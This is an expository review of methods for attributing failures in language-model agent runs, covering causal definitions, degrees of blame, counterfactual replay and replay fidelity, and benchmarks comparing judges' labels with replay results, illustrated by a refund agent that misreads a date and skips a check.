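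Fischer thinks the main use of an explicit ordering is to show what people disagree about. His example is a dispute over whether sea rescues by charities caused a rise in migrant deaths in the central Mediterranean between 2015 and 2016. The European border agency Frontex said that rescues near the Libyan coast encouraged more dangerous crossings. Fischer reads the main criticism of this claim as an attack on the agency's causal model. Someone could also accept the model and object that people ought to be rescued, which would be a disagreement about norms. The dispute about R is also about norms, since both sides accept the equations. The shop could limit later adjustments to its ordering by writing it down before anyone reads the failed run.

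### Whose norm applies to an agent?

The shop's rule book supplies a prescriptive norm. We could also use a statistical norm based on the agent's own habits, but then an error it nearly always makes would count as normal.

Given the frequencies above, a misread date and a skipped check are typical of this agent. K's witness is therefore less normal than the actual run. The shared witness for P and M has a more typical policy but a less typical date than the actual run, so the two are incomparable. R drops out as before. Under this ordering, the wrong refund has no cause.

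We could instead rank worlds by their total probability. The actual combination of mistakes has a probability of 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.126. The witness for P and M is more probable, at 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.216, so both count as causes again. K's most probable witness, in which the agent also reads the right policy, is less probable than the actual combination, at 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.056, so K still does not count as a cause.

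| Event | Rule book | Agent's habits, variable by variable | Agent's habits, total probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Cause | Not a cause | Cause |
| M | Cause | Not a cause | Cause |
| K | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| R | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |

Under both habit-based orderings, the skipped check does not count as a fault, even though it is the agent's most frequent mistake and correcting it would help most. The rule book is therefore the better norm for finding faults.

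Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012), in *Two Types of Typicality*, distinguish what is usual for one agent from what is usual in a population. If most other agents make the check, K is abnormal by the population standard even though it is normal for this agent. The population standard helps less if the other agents run on the same language model and tend to behave the same way.

Halpern and Hitchcock discuss Jonathan Livengood's question of whether people could escape responsibility by building a reputation for negligence. In the example, a neighbor who is known to be unreliable agrees to water some flowers. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that the neighbor is no less to blame, but that people would see the homeowner as part of the cause for choosing someone so unreliable. A shop that knows its agent usually skips the check is in the same position as the homeowner.

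### Wrong on the evidence, and never put right

Some definitions of a faulty step include a prescriptive norm without any ordering of worlds. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a contributing step as one that was wrong given the task and the record up to that point, and whose error was never corrected and contributed to the failure. The definition does not require that correcting the step alone would save the run, because several errors may combine and annotators can seldom rerun the agent to check.

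This suits M, since the misread date contradicts the record and does not have to be a but-for cause. The verdict on P depends on whether the page showed how old it was. K is harder to place because Yeh and colleagues list three ways a step can be wrong, which are inventing information, making a wrong tool call and failing to handle a tool error. Skipping a check seems to be none of these.

For each error, Qi and colleagues also require their system to quote both the agent's mistaken commitment and the text it contradicts, such as an instruction or earlier observation. On customer-service tasks, 52.4% of the critical errors conflicted with the task's instructions and 46.3% with something earlier in the run. On coding tasks, the figures were 73.4% and 24.1%. The shop's rule about checks would be easy to quote, but the agent may never have written anything that conflicts with it. Unlike Yeh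 and colleagues, they can also count an error that took the agent a lot of work to correct.

Yeh and colleagues define errors by a prescriptive norm but detect them by a statistical one. They train a small model on the internal states of agents in 100 successful runs, then flag the steps of a failed run that deviate most from the learned pattern. On a score that combines missed errors and false alarms, their method beat methods that prompt large language models by 20% on tasks like those in training and by 7% on others.

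The method should work well when an agent mostly does what it ought to in its successful runs. The refund agent succeeded in 31.6% of its runs, but in about two-thirds of those it skipped the check and succeeded because the amount happened to be right. A detector trained on these successes would probably treat skipping the check as normal.

### How much blame, given what the agent believed

These definitions ask whether a step was wrong on the evidence, but not how likely the agent thought it was to go wrong. *Causal judgments about atypical actions are influenced by agents' epistemic states* (2021) suggests that people take such beliefs into account even when they judge causes. Such beliefs also determine the degree of blame that Chockler and Halpern gave each marksman in the firing squad. If the agent considered situations 1 to n possible before it acted, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its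 degree of blame for the outcome is

p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ,

where rᵢ is the degree of responsibility its act would have in situation i.

Suppose that when the agent relied on the policy page, it thought there was a 0.2 probability that the page was outdated. If the page is current, relying on it does not contribute to a wrong amount, so the responsibility is 0. If the page is outdated and the agent also misreads the date and skips the check, the responsibility is 1/2. The degree of blame for P is therefore 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.1.

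This assumes that the date is misread in every situation with an outdated page. If the agent had been sure it would read the date correctly, P's responsibility in those situations would be 1 and its blame 0.2. If it had expected to misread the date 70% of the time, the blame would be 0.2 × (0.7 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 1) = 0.13. An agent gets less blame for one mistake if it expects to make another that would be enough by itself to cause the same outcome.

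Overconfidence also lowers blame. An agent that never considered that the page might be outdated has no blame for P, like the doctor who didn't know of the drug's side effects. If we instead use what the agent should have believed, and the page was marked "superseded", the probability is close to 1 and the blame is close to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern note that legal theories differ on whether to judge people by what they believed before acting, what they should have believed, or what they believe afterwards.

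The amount owed can depend on whether blame is judged by what was known before the harm or after it. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Joe sprays his cornfield with an insecticide known to raise a neighbor's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs $300, so before anyone is ill, the expected harm from spraying is $30. Once the neighbor has a cold, there is a 1/3 chance that he would have escaped it without the spraying, so Joe's degree of blame is 1/3, which suggests damages of $100.

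A software agent's beliefs are hard to establish. We could ask the agent how confident it is, but its answer may not match how it acts. Its prefix value, the probability that it succeeds from a given point in the run, doesn't measure its beliefs either, because an agent can be certain of success and still usually fail.

The skipped check shows why the shop shouldn't rely on the agent's own confidence. Skipping it has a responsibility of 1 if the amount is wrong and 0 otherwise, so the blame for K equals the probability the agent gave to a wrong amount. An agent that was 95% sure of its figure gets a blame of only 0.05 for breaking a rule meant to catch confident mistakes. Given the frequencies above, its figure is wrong 76% of the time, so an agent that knew its own record would have a blame of 0.76.

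## How can a counterfactual be tested when later steps react and chance plays a part?

Suppose we rerun the refund process from step P, this time giving the agent the current policy. Since it misreads the date 70% of the time and skips the check 90% of the time, it sends a wrong refund with probability 0.63. This is how often we would expect a wrong refund over many reruns. We can't infer from it what would have happened on this occasion, when the agent did misread the date and skip the check.

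### The same luck or new luck

There are two questions one could ask about the corrected step:

- What would have happened in this very run, if every chance event had gone as it actually did?
- How often would the agent fail if it continued from here many times?

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, describe two ways to test a changed step with a structural causal model. We can infer from the record what the chance events must have been, change the step, and work out the rest of the run with those same chance events, which gives a counterfactual distribution. We can also change the step and draw new chance events, which gives an interventional distribution.

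The two answers can differ widely. If the chance events that led to the misread date and the skipped check don't depend on the policy, the agent would still have misread the date and skipped the check in this run. The wrong refund would certainly have gone out, although it goes out in only 63% of new runs.

Keeping the luck fixed still allows the later steps to change. Suppose the current policy page has a reminder to check every amount, and the agent always obeys it. With the luck unchanged, the agent reads the reminder, checks the amount and pays the right refund. If we instead keep the later steps as recorded, the agent skips the check and the refund is wrong.

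A customer who wants compensation for one wrong refund is asking the first question, as a court does in a malpractice case. When the shop decides what to repair, it is mostly asking the second question.

### Why the probabilities may not settle it

The trouble with the first question is that it may have no unique answer, even for someone who knows every probability exactly. To see why, picture the agent's luck as a number drawn from 1 to 100 before it reads the date. Here are two ways the number could work:

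| | Misreads the date after the old policy | Misreads the date after the current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism A | On 1–70 | On 1–70 |
| Mechanism B | On 1–70 | On 31–100 |

Under both mechanisms the agent misreads the date 70% of the time, whichever policy it has read. In the actual run it read the old policy and misread the date, so the number was from 1 to 70. If we correct the policy and keep the number, the agent is certain to misread the date under A. Under B it does so only if the number was above 30, which has a probability of 40/70, or 57%. No amount of rerunning can tell A from B, because each rerun draws one number under one policy, and we never see what would have happened with the same number under the other policy.

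When a step has only two possible results, one can rule out mechanisms like B by assuming monotonicity, which means that a change that makes a result at least as likely overall never prevents that result in an individual case. Oberst and Sontag call this assumption plausible but untestable. They wanted a similar assumption for steps with more than two possible results, and they motivate it with an example that has four. The shop version below uses their probabilities.

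| What the agent does next | After the old policy | After the current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Offers store credit | 25% | 0% |
| Pays in full | 25% | 25% |
| Asks for a receipt | 30% | 25% |
| Pays half | 20% | 50% |

In the actual run, the agent read the old policy and paid in full. If we assign the numbers from 1 to 100 to the actions in the order of the table, the agent's number was between 26 and 50. If the agent had read the current policy, those numbers would belong to "asks for a receipt". But if we list "pays half" before "asks for a receipt", they would belong to "pays half". So correcting the policy would have saved this run under one ordering but not the other, and both orderings match the probabilities exactly.

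The first ordering has an odd consequence. Correcting the policy made asking for a receipt less likely and left paying in full as likely as before, yet the agent switches from paying in full to asking for a receipt. Oberst and Sontag exclude this with a condition they call counterfactual stability. Let pᵢ be the probability of the result that occurred and pⱼ that of some other result, and let p′ᵢ and p′ⱼ be their probabilities after the change. If

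p′ᵢ/pᵢ ≥ p′ⱼ/pⱼ,

then the change cannot switch the result from i to j. In the table, only "pays half" became relatively more likely than "pays in full", so the agent either pays in full again or pays half.

A mechanism that satisfies the condition is the Gumbel-max model. Each possible result j gets a random bonus gⱼ, drawn from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution named after the statistician Emil Gumbel, and the result is the one with the highest total:

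result = the j that maximizes log pⱼ + gⱼ.

To answer a question about one run, we draw sets of bonuses that would have produced the recorded result, then hold each set fixed while we switch to the new probabilities. In the example, the agent pays in full again in 77% of the draws and pays half in the other 23%. So the chance that correcting the policy would have led to the right payment in this run is 0, 1 or 0.23, depending on the mechanism. In new runs, the chance is 0.5 under all three mechanisms.

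Gumbel-max gives a definite answer because it assumes a particular mechanism, and Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data alone cannot distinguish this mechanism from others with the same probabilities. They use it to find individual cases to examine more closely. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, about 10% of 1,000 patients died but, according to their model, would probably have lived under a new treatment rule. In fact the new rule was worse. The model had no information on blood glucose, and a doctor comparing the imagined course of treatment with the patient's chart could see that the rule stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low.

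### Luck inside a language model

A language model writes by drawing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from a list of probabilities. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) apply the Gumbel-max model to these draws. The second paper infers the random bonuses behind a recorded text, changes the model, and generates the text again with the same bonuses.

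Agents have an advantage over patients here. Ordinary software draws an agent's tokens, so whoever runs the model can make that software use Gumbel bonuses and store them. The program then determines the mechanism, so "the same luck" has a definite meaning.

Reusing the same random draws in a counterfactual may preserve the text of an agent's choice but not its meaning. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent in a text game that meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. To test what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle instead, we could keep the same random token draws. That makes "2" more likely, because the agent drew "2" before, but in the jungle option 2 is to face the lion. We would expect the agent to be cautious again, since it hid from the bear.

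Pona and colleagues therefore infer the luck at the level of meaning. They first classify the recorded action, here as cautious or brave. They then work out how cautious the agent would have been in the new situation and choose among the actions that fit. In their experiments, the agent's behavior was more consistent between the real and imagined situations with this method than with token-level luck. But the result depends on the choice of categories. For the refund agent, "misread a date" and "said 15 days" both fairly describe step M, and they could lead to different predictions.

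### A definition for steps that react to each other

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, build a definition of actual causation for processes like these. The model in their title describes several agents who act over time, each seeing only part of the situation. They write it as a structural causal model by giving every variable its own independent source of luck, U:

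- The state of the world depends on the previous state, the previous actions and U.
- What an agent observes depends on the state and U.
- What an agent knows (its information state) depends on what it knew before, its last action, its new observation and U.
- What an agent does depends on what it knows and U.

Once we fix every random outcome, the process can follow only one trajectory. To test an action, we replace it with another and solve the equations again with the same random outcomes, so later decisions react to the change.

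Triantafyllou and colleagues think the existing definitions go wrong when later decisions react to earlier ones, and they add two conditions. The first, counterfactual eligibility, comes from an example in which an assassin has two chances to poison a glass of water and will poison it unless he already has. He does so at the first chance, leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies. If we undo the first poisoning, he uses the second chance and the victim still dies. The smallest set of actions whose change saves the victim is therefore "poisoned it the first time and left it alone the second time", and under the but-for test that whole set is the cause.

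An assassin who has poisoned the water leaves it alone afterwards only because he has already poisoned it, so it is strange to count leaving it alone as part of the cause of death. An agent that pays a refund unless it has already paid would raise the same problem, since its later decision not to pay again would become part of the cause. Under counterfactual eligibility, an action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have known the same things when choosing it in the imagined run.

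The second condition concerns the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, which allows us to hold other events fixed as they actually happened. For example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard could not have prevented the death. But if we keep the poison in the wine and move the antidote there, the victim lives, so the bodyguard's choice is a cause under this definition.

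The assassin's choice of the wine is a cause even with nothing frozen. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore require the cause and its contingency together to be as small as possible. The bodyguard's choice with the frozen poisoning fails this test because it contains a smaller set that works alone. They add that ranking worlds by normality doesn't help in this story, because if it is normal for the assassin to avoid the antidote, nothing counts as a cause under the extended Halpern–Pearl definitions.

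Their own definition starts from a smallest set of actions that, if changed, would have prevented the outcome. The actions in this set that the agent chose with the same information in both runs form the cause, and those chosen with different information form the contingency.

For the refund run, the smallest sets are {K}, {R} and {P, M}. K and R are causes, as before. In {P, M}, giving the agent the current policy changes what it knows when it reads the date, so P is a cause under the contingency that the agent reads the date correctly. M is neither a cause nor part of one. If the agent had read the date first, the verdicts on P and M would swap.

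A language-model agent can usually see its whole record, so changing any step changes its information at every later one. For a single agent of this kind, the condition means that a cause can never contain more than one step, and whenever several changes are needed together, the earliest step counts as the whole cause. The condition makes good sense for the assassin, whose second decision depended on his first, but less sense for a date that the agent would have misread whatever policy it had seen. One could avoid the problem by counting as information only what bears on the decision, but someone would have to decide which parts of the record do.

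### What the card games showed

To find out how often the definitions disagree, Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated a team version of the card game Goofspiel. Each round, a prize card is turned up, the four players each bid a card from their hand, and the team with the higher total takes the prize. Two agents with fixed rules played against two opponents who chose partly at random. The researchers searched 250 games that the agents failed to win, each four to eight rounds long, for every cause of the failure.

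The lists were long. Even a five-round game that ended 0–0, with every player always bidding the card that matched the prize, had 19 combinations of a cause, an alternative action and a contingency under the new definition.

In the six-round games, the two agents made 12 decisions between them. In at least half of these games, the modified Halpern–Pearl definition counted two or more decisions that failed counterfactual eligibility as parts of causes, and the but-for test counted three or more. Correcting such violations changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by at most 50% to 112% in total, depending on the method of calculation. With Chockler and Halpern's degree, however, enforcing the second condition made a difference in only one of the 250 games.

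These counts show that the definitions often disagree in long processes, but not which definition is right, because Triantafyllou and colleagues chose the conditions that define a violation.

They also noticed a loophole: an assassin's degree of responsibility is halved if he is more determined to kill. An assassin who would never have tried again has a degree of 1, but one who would have used a second chance has a degree of 1/2, because saving the victim then takes two changes. They close the loophole by not counting changes to an agent's own later actions when calculating that agent's degree.

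All of this assumes that we know the chance outcomes behind the run. Triantafyllou and Radanovic's follow-up paper, *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023), drops that assumption. It samples many sets of chance outcomes that would have produced the recorded run, calculates responsibility under each and takes the average. If the record contains too little information about the chance outcomes, the average can stay far from the true value even with unlimited computing time.

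### Redraw a step and run on

The second question, how often the agent would fail from here, needs no theory of luck. We can run the agent and count. This is what Shah's Causal Agent Replay does. For each step of a failed run, the system

1. restores the situation in which the agent made the decision,
2. has the same model decide again,
3. lets the agent continue to the end,
4. repeats this many times and compares the share of failures with the recorded failure.

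It can also force a particular action, replace a tool's output, edit the agent's history or switch to another model from that step on. Redrawing is the basic operation because it changes only the random draw.

We can work out what the system would find on the refund run if we assume, as before, that this agent opens the old policy 20% of the time and always pays in the end.

| Step redrawn | What the agent decides again | Wrong refunds |
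|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | Policy, date and check | 68.4% |
| P | Policy, date and check | 68.4% |
| M | Date and check | 90% |
| K | Check | 90% |
| R | Payment only | 100% |

The order lookup was correct and did not affect the amount, yet redrawing it appears to matter as much as redrawing P, because redrawing an early step also redraws every step after it. Likewise, redrawing M helps only because the agent gets another chance to make the check.

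Shah's rule avoids this by naming the latest step with a clear effect, which Shah calls the point of commitment. Here that step is K, since nothing helps once the agent has skipped the check. The confidence interval for the step's effect must exclude zero, which takes a fair number of reruns. If we redraw K only ten times, there is a 35% chance that the agent skips the check every time, and K then seems to have no effect.

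Shah's rule picks out the last step at which the run could still have been saved, which is not necessarily the step that most reduced its chance of success. Before the agent opened the policy page, it had a 31.6% chance of sending the right refund. Opening the old policy (P) lowered this prefix value to 10%, and skipping the check (K) lowered it to zero, so P did more damage than K by that measure. In *March v Stramare*, the appeal court put all the responsibility on the last person to act, which is a little like applying Shah's rule, but the High Court disagreed.

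Redrawing also misses mistakes that an agent always makes. If this agent skipped the check every time, redrawing K would never help, and K would look as harmless as the payment. Forcing the agent to make the check would reveal the effect. So a redraw tests whether the agent could easily have done better at a step, but a forced correction is needed to test whether doing better would have helped.

Shah tested the system on small artificial models with known answers. In one, the middle step of three decided the outcome, and the rule identified that step. In another, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong. Shah gives their combined effect as 0.91, so redrawing both steps lowers the probability of failure from 1 to 0.09. This implies that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn, since 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

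Looking at one step at a time gives the wrong total here. If we redraw one step and hold the other at its mistake, the failure rate falls by 0.7. The same is true of the other step, and the two effects add up to 1.4. The Shapley value corrects this by averaging over the orders in which we could hold the steps at their mistakes. Holding one step while redrawing the other raises the failure rate from 0.09 to 0.3, and holding the second as well raises it from 0.3 to 1. Each step's share is therefore

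½ × (0.3 − 0.09) + ½ × (1 − 0.3) = 0.455.

Shah's system estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for a third, irrelevant step, with a total of 0.909. So the calculation works when the model is known and rerunning it takes little compute. Shah did not measure how often the system finds the right step in real runs, and left out tools with irreversible effects.

### When one success is enough

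*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a more lenient test. A language model writes three slightly edited replacements for each step of a failed run. The system tries them in turn, working out the later steps each time, and counts the original step as responsible if any of them leads to success.

Trying several replacements for a step and blaming it if any of them works suits someone who wants a repair, because one success is enough. It is weak evidence about causes when chance affects the later steps. Suppose we replaced the harmless order lookup three times and let the refund agent continue freely. Each attempt would have a 31.6% chance of success, so at least one would succeed 68% of the time, and we would usually blame the lookup wrongly. An average over many attempts would also include these chance successes, but we could measure their rate and subtract it. *ReplayRCA*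 (Canale and Soulis, 2026) does this by also replaying the agent's original action and counting how often the run succeeds anyway.

Bonagiri and colleagues repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. It is hard to read this as the share of failures with a known cause, because the repairs were not all tested the same way. On the programming tasks the system ran the repaired code, but on the web-browsing tasks a language model predicted whether the repaired run would have succeeded. When the researchers checked 30 of these repairs on each of two sets of browsing tasks, about 91% and 86% held up.

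The model that wrote the repairs was shown the correct answer and told not to use it directly. On the harder set of web-search questions, the system repaired 21.9% of the failures, and withholding the answer lowered that rate by 21 percentage points. Withholding it made little difference on school mathematics and slightly raised the rate on programming. Replacing almost any step can make a run succeed if the replacement introduces the answer.

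In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems to measure how much of a repair's success could be luck. Starting the whole task again, with or without feedback on the failed answer, rescued at most 6.90% of the runs within three attempts. Replaying the record up to a suspicious step and correcting the agent there rescued 20.15% in a single attempt. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain most of the targeted repairs, at least on tasks this hard for the agents. On easier tasks, a fresh start would succeed more often, so a success after a correction would be weaker evidence that the correction caused it.

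### What makes a replay trustworthy

Every such test assumes that the restored situation is the one the agent was actually in. Luan and colleagues set their language model to temperature 0, so that it always picked the most probable token, and reran the tasks from the start. Only 68% of these reruns ended in the same failure. When they replayed the recorded model and tool responses up to the step in question and ran only the rest live, the share rose to 81%.

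Some of the variation comes from the way companies host the models. Shah explains that small rounding differences, which depend on the other requests a server is handling, can change a word even at temperature 0. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) resent three requests to a hosted model with the same wording and random seed (the number that starts a random sequence), and the text differed in all four comparisons. On a model they ran themselves, all 34 calls matched.

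Their main experiment shows that a replay can differ from the original run even without a language model. They used a simulated environment in which tools fail at random, with a fixed script in place of an agent. At each of 24 points, they saved a snapshot, restored it in five copies and let the script continue. The snapshots were identical byte for byte, and the five copies agreed with each other at all 24 points. But they differed from the original run at 9 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time.

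The snapshot did not contain the position in the stream of random numbers, so each rerun started from the beginning of the same stream, while the original run was already partway through it. The reruns therefore drew the same numbers as each other but different ones from the original. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored the position, the reruns matched the original at all 24 points. Rebuilding the situation by replaying the recorded steps from the start also worked.

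This result matters for fault-finding because the obvious test, comparing the copies with each other, would have revealed nothing. Comparing only the outcomes would have made the replay look perfect, because the script retried each failed tool call and the final grade never changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test whether such differences change what a real agent does.

How exact a replay has to be depends on the question. To find out what would have happened in this particular run, we need the same random draws, which may be impossible to reproduce with a hosted model. To find out how often the agent would fail, we only need draws from the same distribution, made separately for each repetition. Five repetitions that share one random stream give the same tool failures five times, so they count as one observation of those failures.

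Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to report how well their replays matched an unedited run before they draw conclusions from an edited one. They found no earlier study of language-model agents that did so. Shah proposes reporting how often a replayed action matches the recorded one, but gives no figure.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, show how much the match between a replay and the original run depends on what is compared. They replayed 71 failed runs in a simulated world of phone apps, running the agent's recorded code unchanged. With the declared settings, 42 replays matched the record in printed text, database changes and final verdict. When they also reset the random numbers before every interaction, 68 matched. When they ignored the printed text, the gap between the two methods shrank from 26 runs to 4.

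Most of the mismatches were different login tokens, the strings of characters that prove a user has logged in. Recorded code does the same thing whatever text it receives, but a live agent reads the text and could react to the difference.

Two replays could match on all three counts and still differ. In one such pair, Liu and Lu made the same extra request in both replays, for a password-reset code. The replies looked the same, but the databases now held different codes because the replays were at different points in their random number sequences. In the same pair, a short program logged out and then tried to add to a playlist using an old login token. It succeeded in one replay and got an error in the other. A correction inserted after such a replay might work or fail for reasons unrelated to the correction.

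### Changing what the agent was shown or changing the world

Even with a perfect replay, "correct the policy" can mean two things. We could edit the record so that the agent sees the current policy, or go back and have it read the current policy before it does anything else. The results differ if the agent has already acted on the mistake.

In the nine-step version of the refund run, the agent fills in the refund form at step 5 and writes to the customer at step 6. Suppose we stop the run just before the payment and replace the old policy in the agent's record with the current one. The form still shows the full price, and the agent has already told the customer to expect it. If the agent then pays in full, we learn that having the correct policy in its record was not enough to make it question the form, but not what it would have done if it had read the correct policy at the start, because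 it would then have filled in the form differently.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe the first test as measuring the direct effect of what the agent is shown, given the world as it is. They warn that a repaired record combined with a damaged world may never arise naturally. Measuring the whole effect of a mistake requires restarting from before it happened or repairing the record and the world together.

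One of the earlier experiments they review changed only what the model saw. It presented wrong claims from a model's own reasoning, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a stored memory. The model then explicitly corrected them 23 to 93 percentage points more often. *Beyond Skill Evolution* uses the same kind of test, editing the information in view at one decision.

Another experiment instead changed the code that agents started from. Coding agents had to fix several bugs in a row in the same program. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each fix from a copy in which all the earlier bugs had been repaired correctly, but only 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier work.

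For the refund agent, which repair to try depends on this difference. If the agent stops and corrects the form when shown the current policy just before the payment, a late reminder may be enough. If it still pays in full, the shop has to show it the right policy before step 5 or have the payment tool compare the form with the policy.

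## Do the steps that judges mark match the steps that replay shows to matter?

Replaying an agent hundreds of times is expensive, so most researchers have a judge, either a person or a language model, read the record of a failed run and mark the step at fault. Researchers can use replay to check the judges, but it helps to know first how often the judges agree with one another.

### How well models match the experts' labels

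Much of this research uses Who&When, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts divided up the runs and, for each one, named one agent and one step at fault and gave a reason. They marked 15% to 30% of their labels as uncertain and discussed those until all three agreed. Each expert then checked another's labels. The work took each of them 23 to 31 hours.

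In 2025, the best method for naming the agent at fault was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for naming the faulty step was right only 14.2% of the time. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, got much better answers just by asking newer models for the faulty step. *ReCast* gets similar results by training a small network on the internal states of a language model that has read the run.

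Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, also use internal states, but they need step labels only to choose their method's settings. They observe that later steps often look worse than the mistake that caused them. In one run, an agent clicks on the wrong link, lands on an irrelevant page and then spends many steps trying to recover. Their method scores how suspicious each step looks, then passes part of each later step's score back to the earlier steps it drew on.

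| Correct step named | Short runs (automatically built teams) | Longer runs (hand-built team) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, best 2025 method for each | 25.5% | 8.8% |
| *ReCast* | 45.4% | 33.3% |
| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| Best model in Zheng and colleagues | 52.4% | 39.3% |

The best model now identifies the right agent in 82.1% of the longer runs. Differences of a few points between the newer methods mean little because each team used a different portion of the benchmark. Zheng and colleagues' percentages for the longer runs are consistent with a test set of only 28 runs.

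Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal states of small models. For one 3-billion-parameter model, the classifier identified the right step in 46.0% of the short runs, while the model's own answers were right in 22.2% at best. They conclude that such models hold information about the faulty step that is missing from their answers. But the classifier was trained on the experts' labels, so it may partly have learned where these experts tend to put them.

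### Experts who disagree

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) doubt that a failed run has a single right answer. For their benchmark, MP-Bench, three experts separately reviewed the same 289 runs and marked every step they thought had led to the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, 56.1% were marked by only one expert and 16.2% by all three. Pairs of experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases.

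In and colleagues say experts disagree because they have different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. An expert who expects the agents to search the web first may blame the step where they started writing code instead, while one who finds that acceptable will blame a different step. On this view both can be right, so MP-Bench keeps all the marked steps and ranks them by how many experts chose them.

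Some of the disagreement may arise simply because the experts could mark as many steps as they liked. An expert who marks every slip will differ from one who marks only serious errors, even if they agree about which error was worst. On the refund run, one expert might mark P, M and K and another only K, even though they agree about what happened.

In and colleagues also had language models rank the steps and scored each ranking from 0 to 1 by how well it matched the experts'. On the longer runs, the best model scored 0.44 and a random ranking scored 0.13. They conclude that models had seemed bad at this task because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. That can't be the whole explanation, since newer models also do much better than older ones on Who&When, which still accepts only one.

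Replay can settle part of such a dispute. If one expert blames the choice to write code and another blames a later search, we can correct each step separately and count how often the agents then succeed. If both corrections work, both answers are good. If one never helps, the expert who expected it to help was wrong. But replay can't show which approach the agents should have taken when several would have worked.

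### Measuring where the agent's chances fell

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, used replay to test judges' labels directly. Their prefix value V(hₜ) is the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from hₜ, the history up to and including step t, with the steps it has left. Before the first step, this is the agent's usual success rate on the task. At the end of a failed run, it is 0. The drop at step t is

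Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ).

A step's share of the loss is its drop in value divided by the value at the start of the run. The shares of a failed run add up to 1, and a step that improves the agent's chances has a negative share. Shen and colleagues call the step with the largest drop the decisive step. This differs from the decisive error in Who&When, which is a mistake whose correction would have saved the run. Shen and colleagues define the point of no return as the first step after which they can be 95% confident, at every later point, that the value is at most 0.15.

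For the refund run, the error rates assumed earlier give the following curve.

| After this step | Prefix value | Drop | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | 0.316 | 0 | 0% |
| P (old policy) | 0.100 | 0.216 | 68% |
| M (misread date) | 0.100 | 0 | 0% |
| K (skipped check) | 0 | 0.100 | 32% |
| R (payment) | 0 | 0 | 0% |

P is the decisive step. If we knew these values exactly, P would also be the point of no return, although the agent would still succeed one time in ten from there. M has no drop because the old policy had already made the amount wrong. If the agent had read the date first, the drop of 0.216 would have occurred at M instead of P.

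Shen and colleagues measured such curves for an agent that fixes reported bugs in Python programs. The agent used the model Qwen3.6-27B and tried each of 150 tasks eight times, with at most 100 steps per run. The researchers took failed runs only from the 21 tasks that the agent had solved between two and six times, because the curve is not very informative when the agent almost always fails or succeeds. They restored situations by rerunning the recorded commands and dropped runs whose results did not match the record, which left 47 failed runs.

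They let the agent continue to the end eight times from each saved point along a run. Where the success rate fell by at least 0.25 between neighboring points, they narrowed down the location of the drop and ran more continuations on both sides of it. This took an average of 331 continuations per failed run, 15,576 in total.

Four OpenAI models then judged the same 47 runs, using instructions that Rahman and colleagues wrote for finding an agent's first mistake. The table breaks down their 188 answers.

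| The judge's answer | Number |
|---|---|
| A step before the decisive one | 67 |
| The decisive step, or one in the short stretch that contained it | 7 |
| A later step, up to the point of no return | 45 |
| A step after the point of no return | 43 |
| "No mistake" | 26 |

The judges named 95 different steps that Shen and colleagues could test directly, with at least 16 continuations from just before each step and 16 from just after it. At 64 of these steps (67%), the success rate did not fall from before the step to after it. It fell by 0.2 or more at only four.

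In one run, the agent was fixing a spacing bug in a plotting library. At step 5 it was reading the right part of the program, and it succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations from there. At step 6 it ran a file search because it had decided that the problem lay elsewhere, and all 32 continuations from there failed. Three judges marked step 17, where the agent first explained its wrong diagnosis in full, and the fourth marked a test at step 49. The search itself was harmless, so a reader could easily pass over it. This run was fairly typical. In 35 of the 47 runs, the decisive step came no later than the agent's first edit to the program, and at that step the agent was usually reading something.

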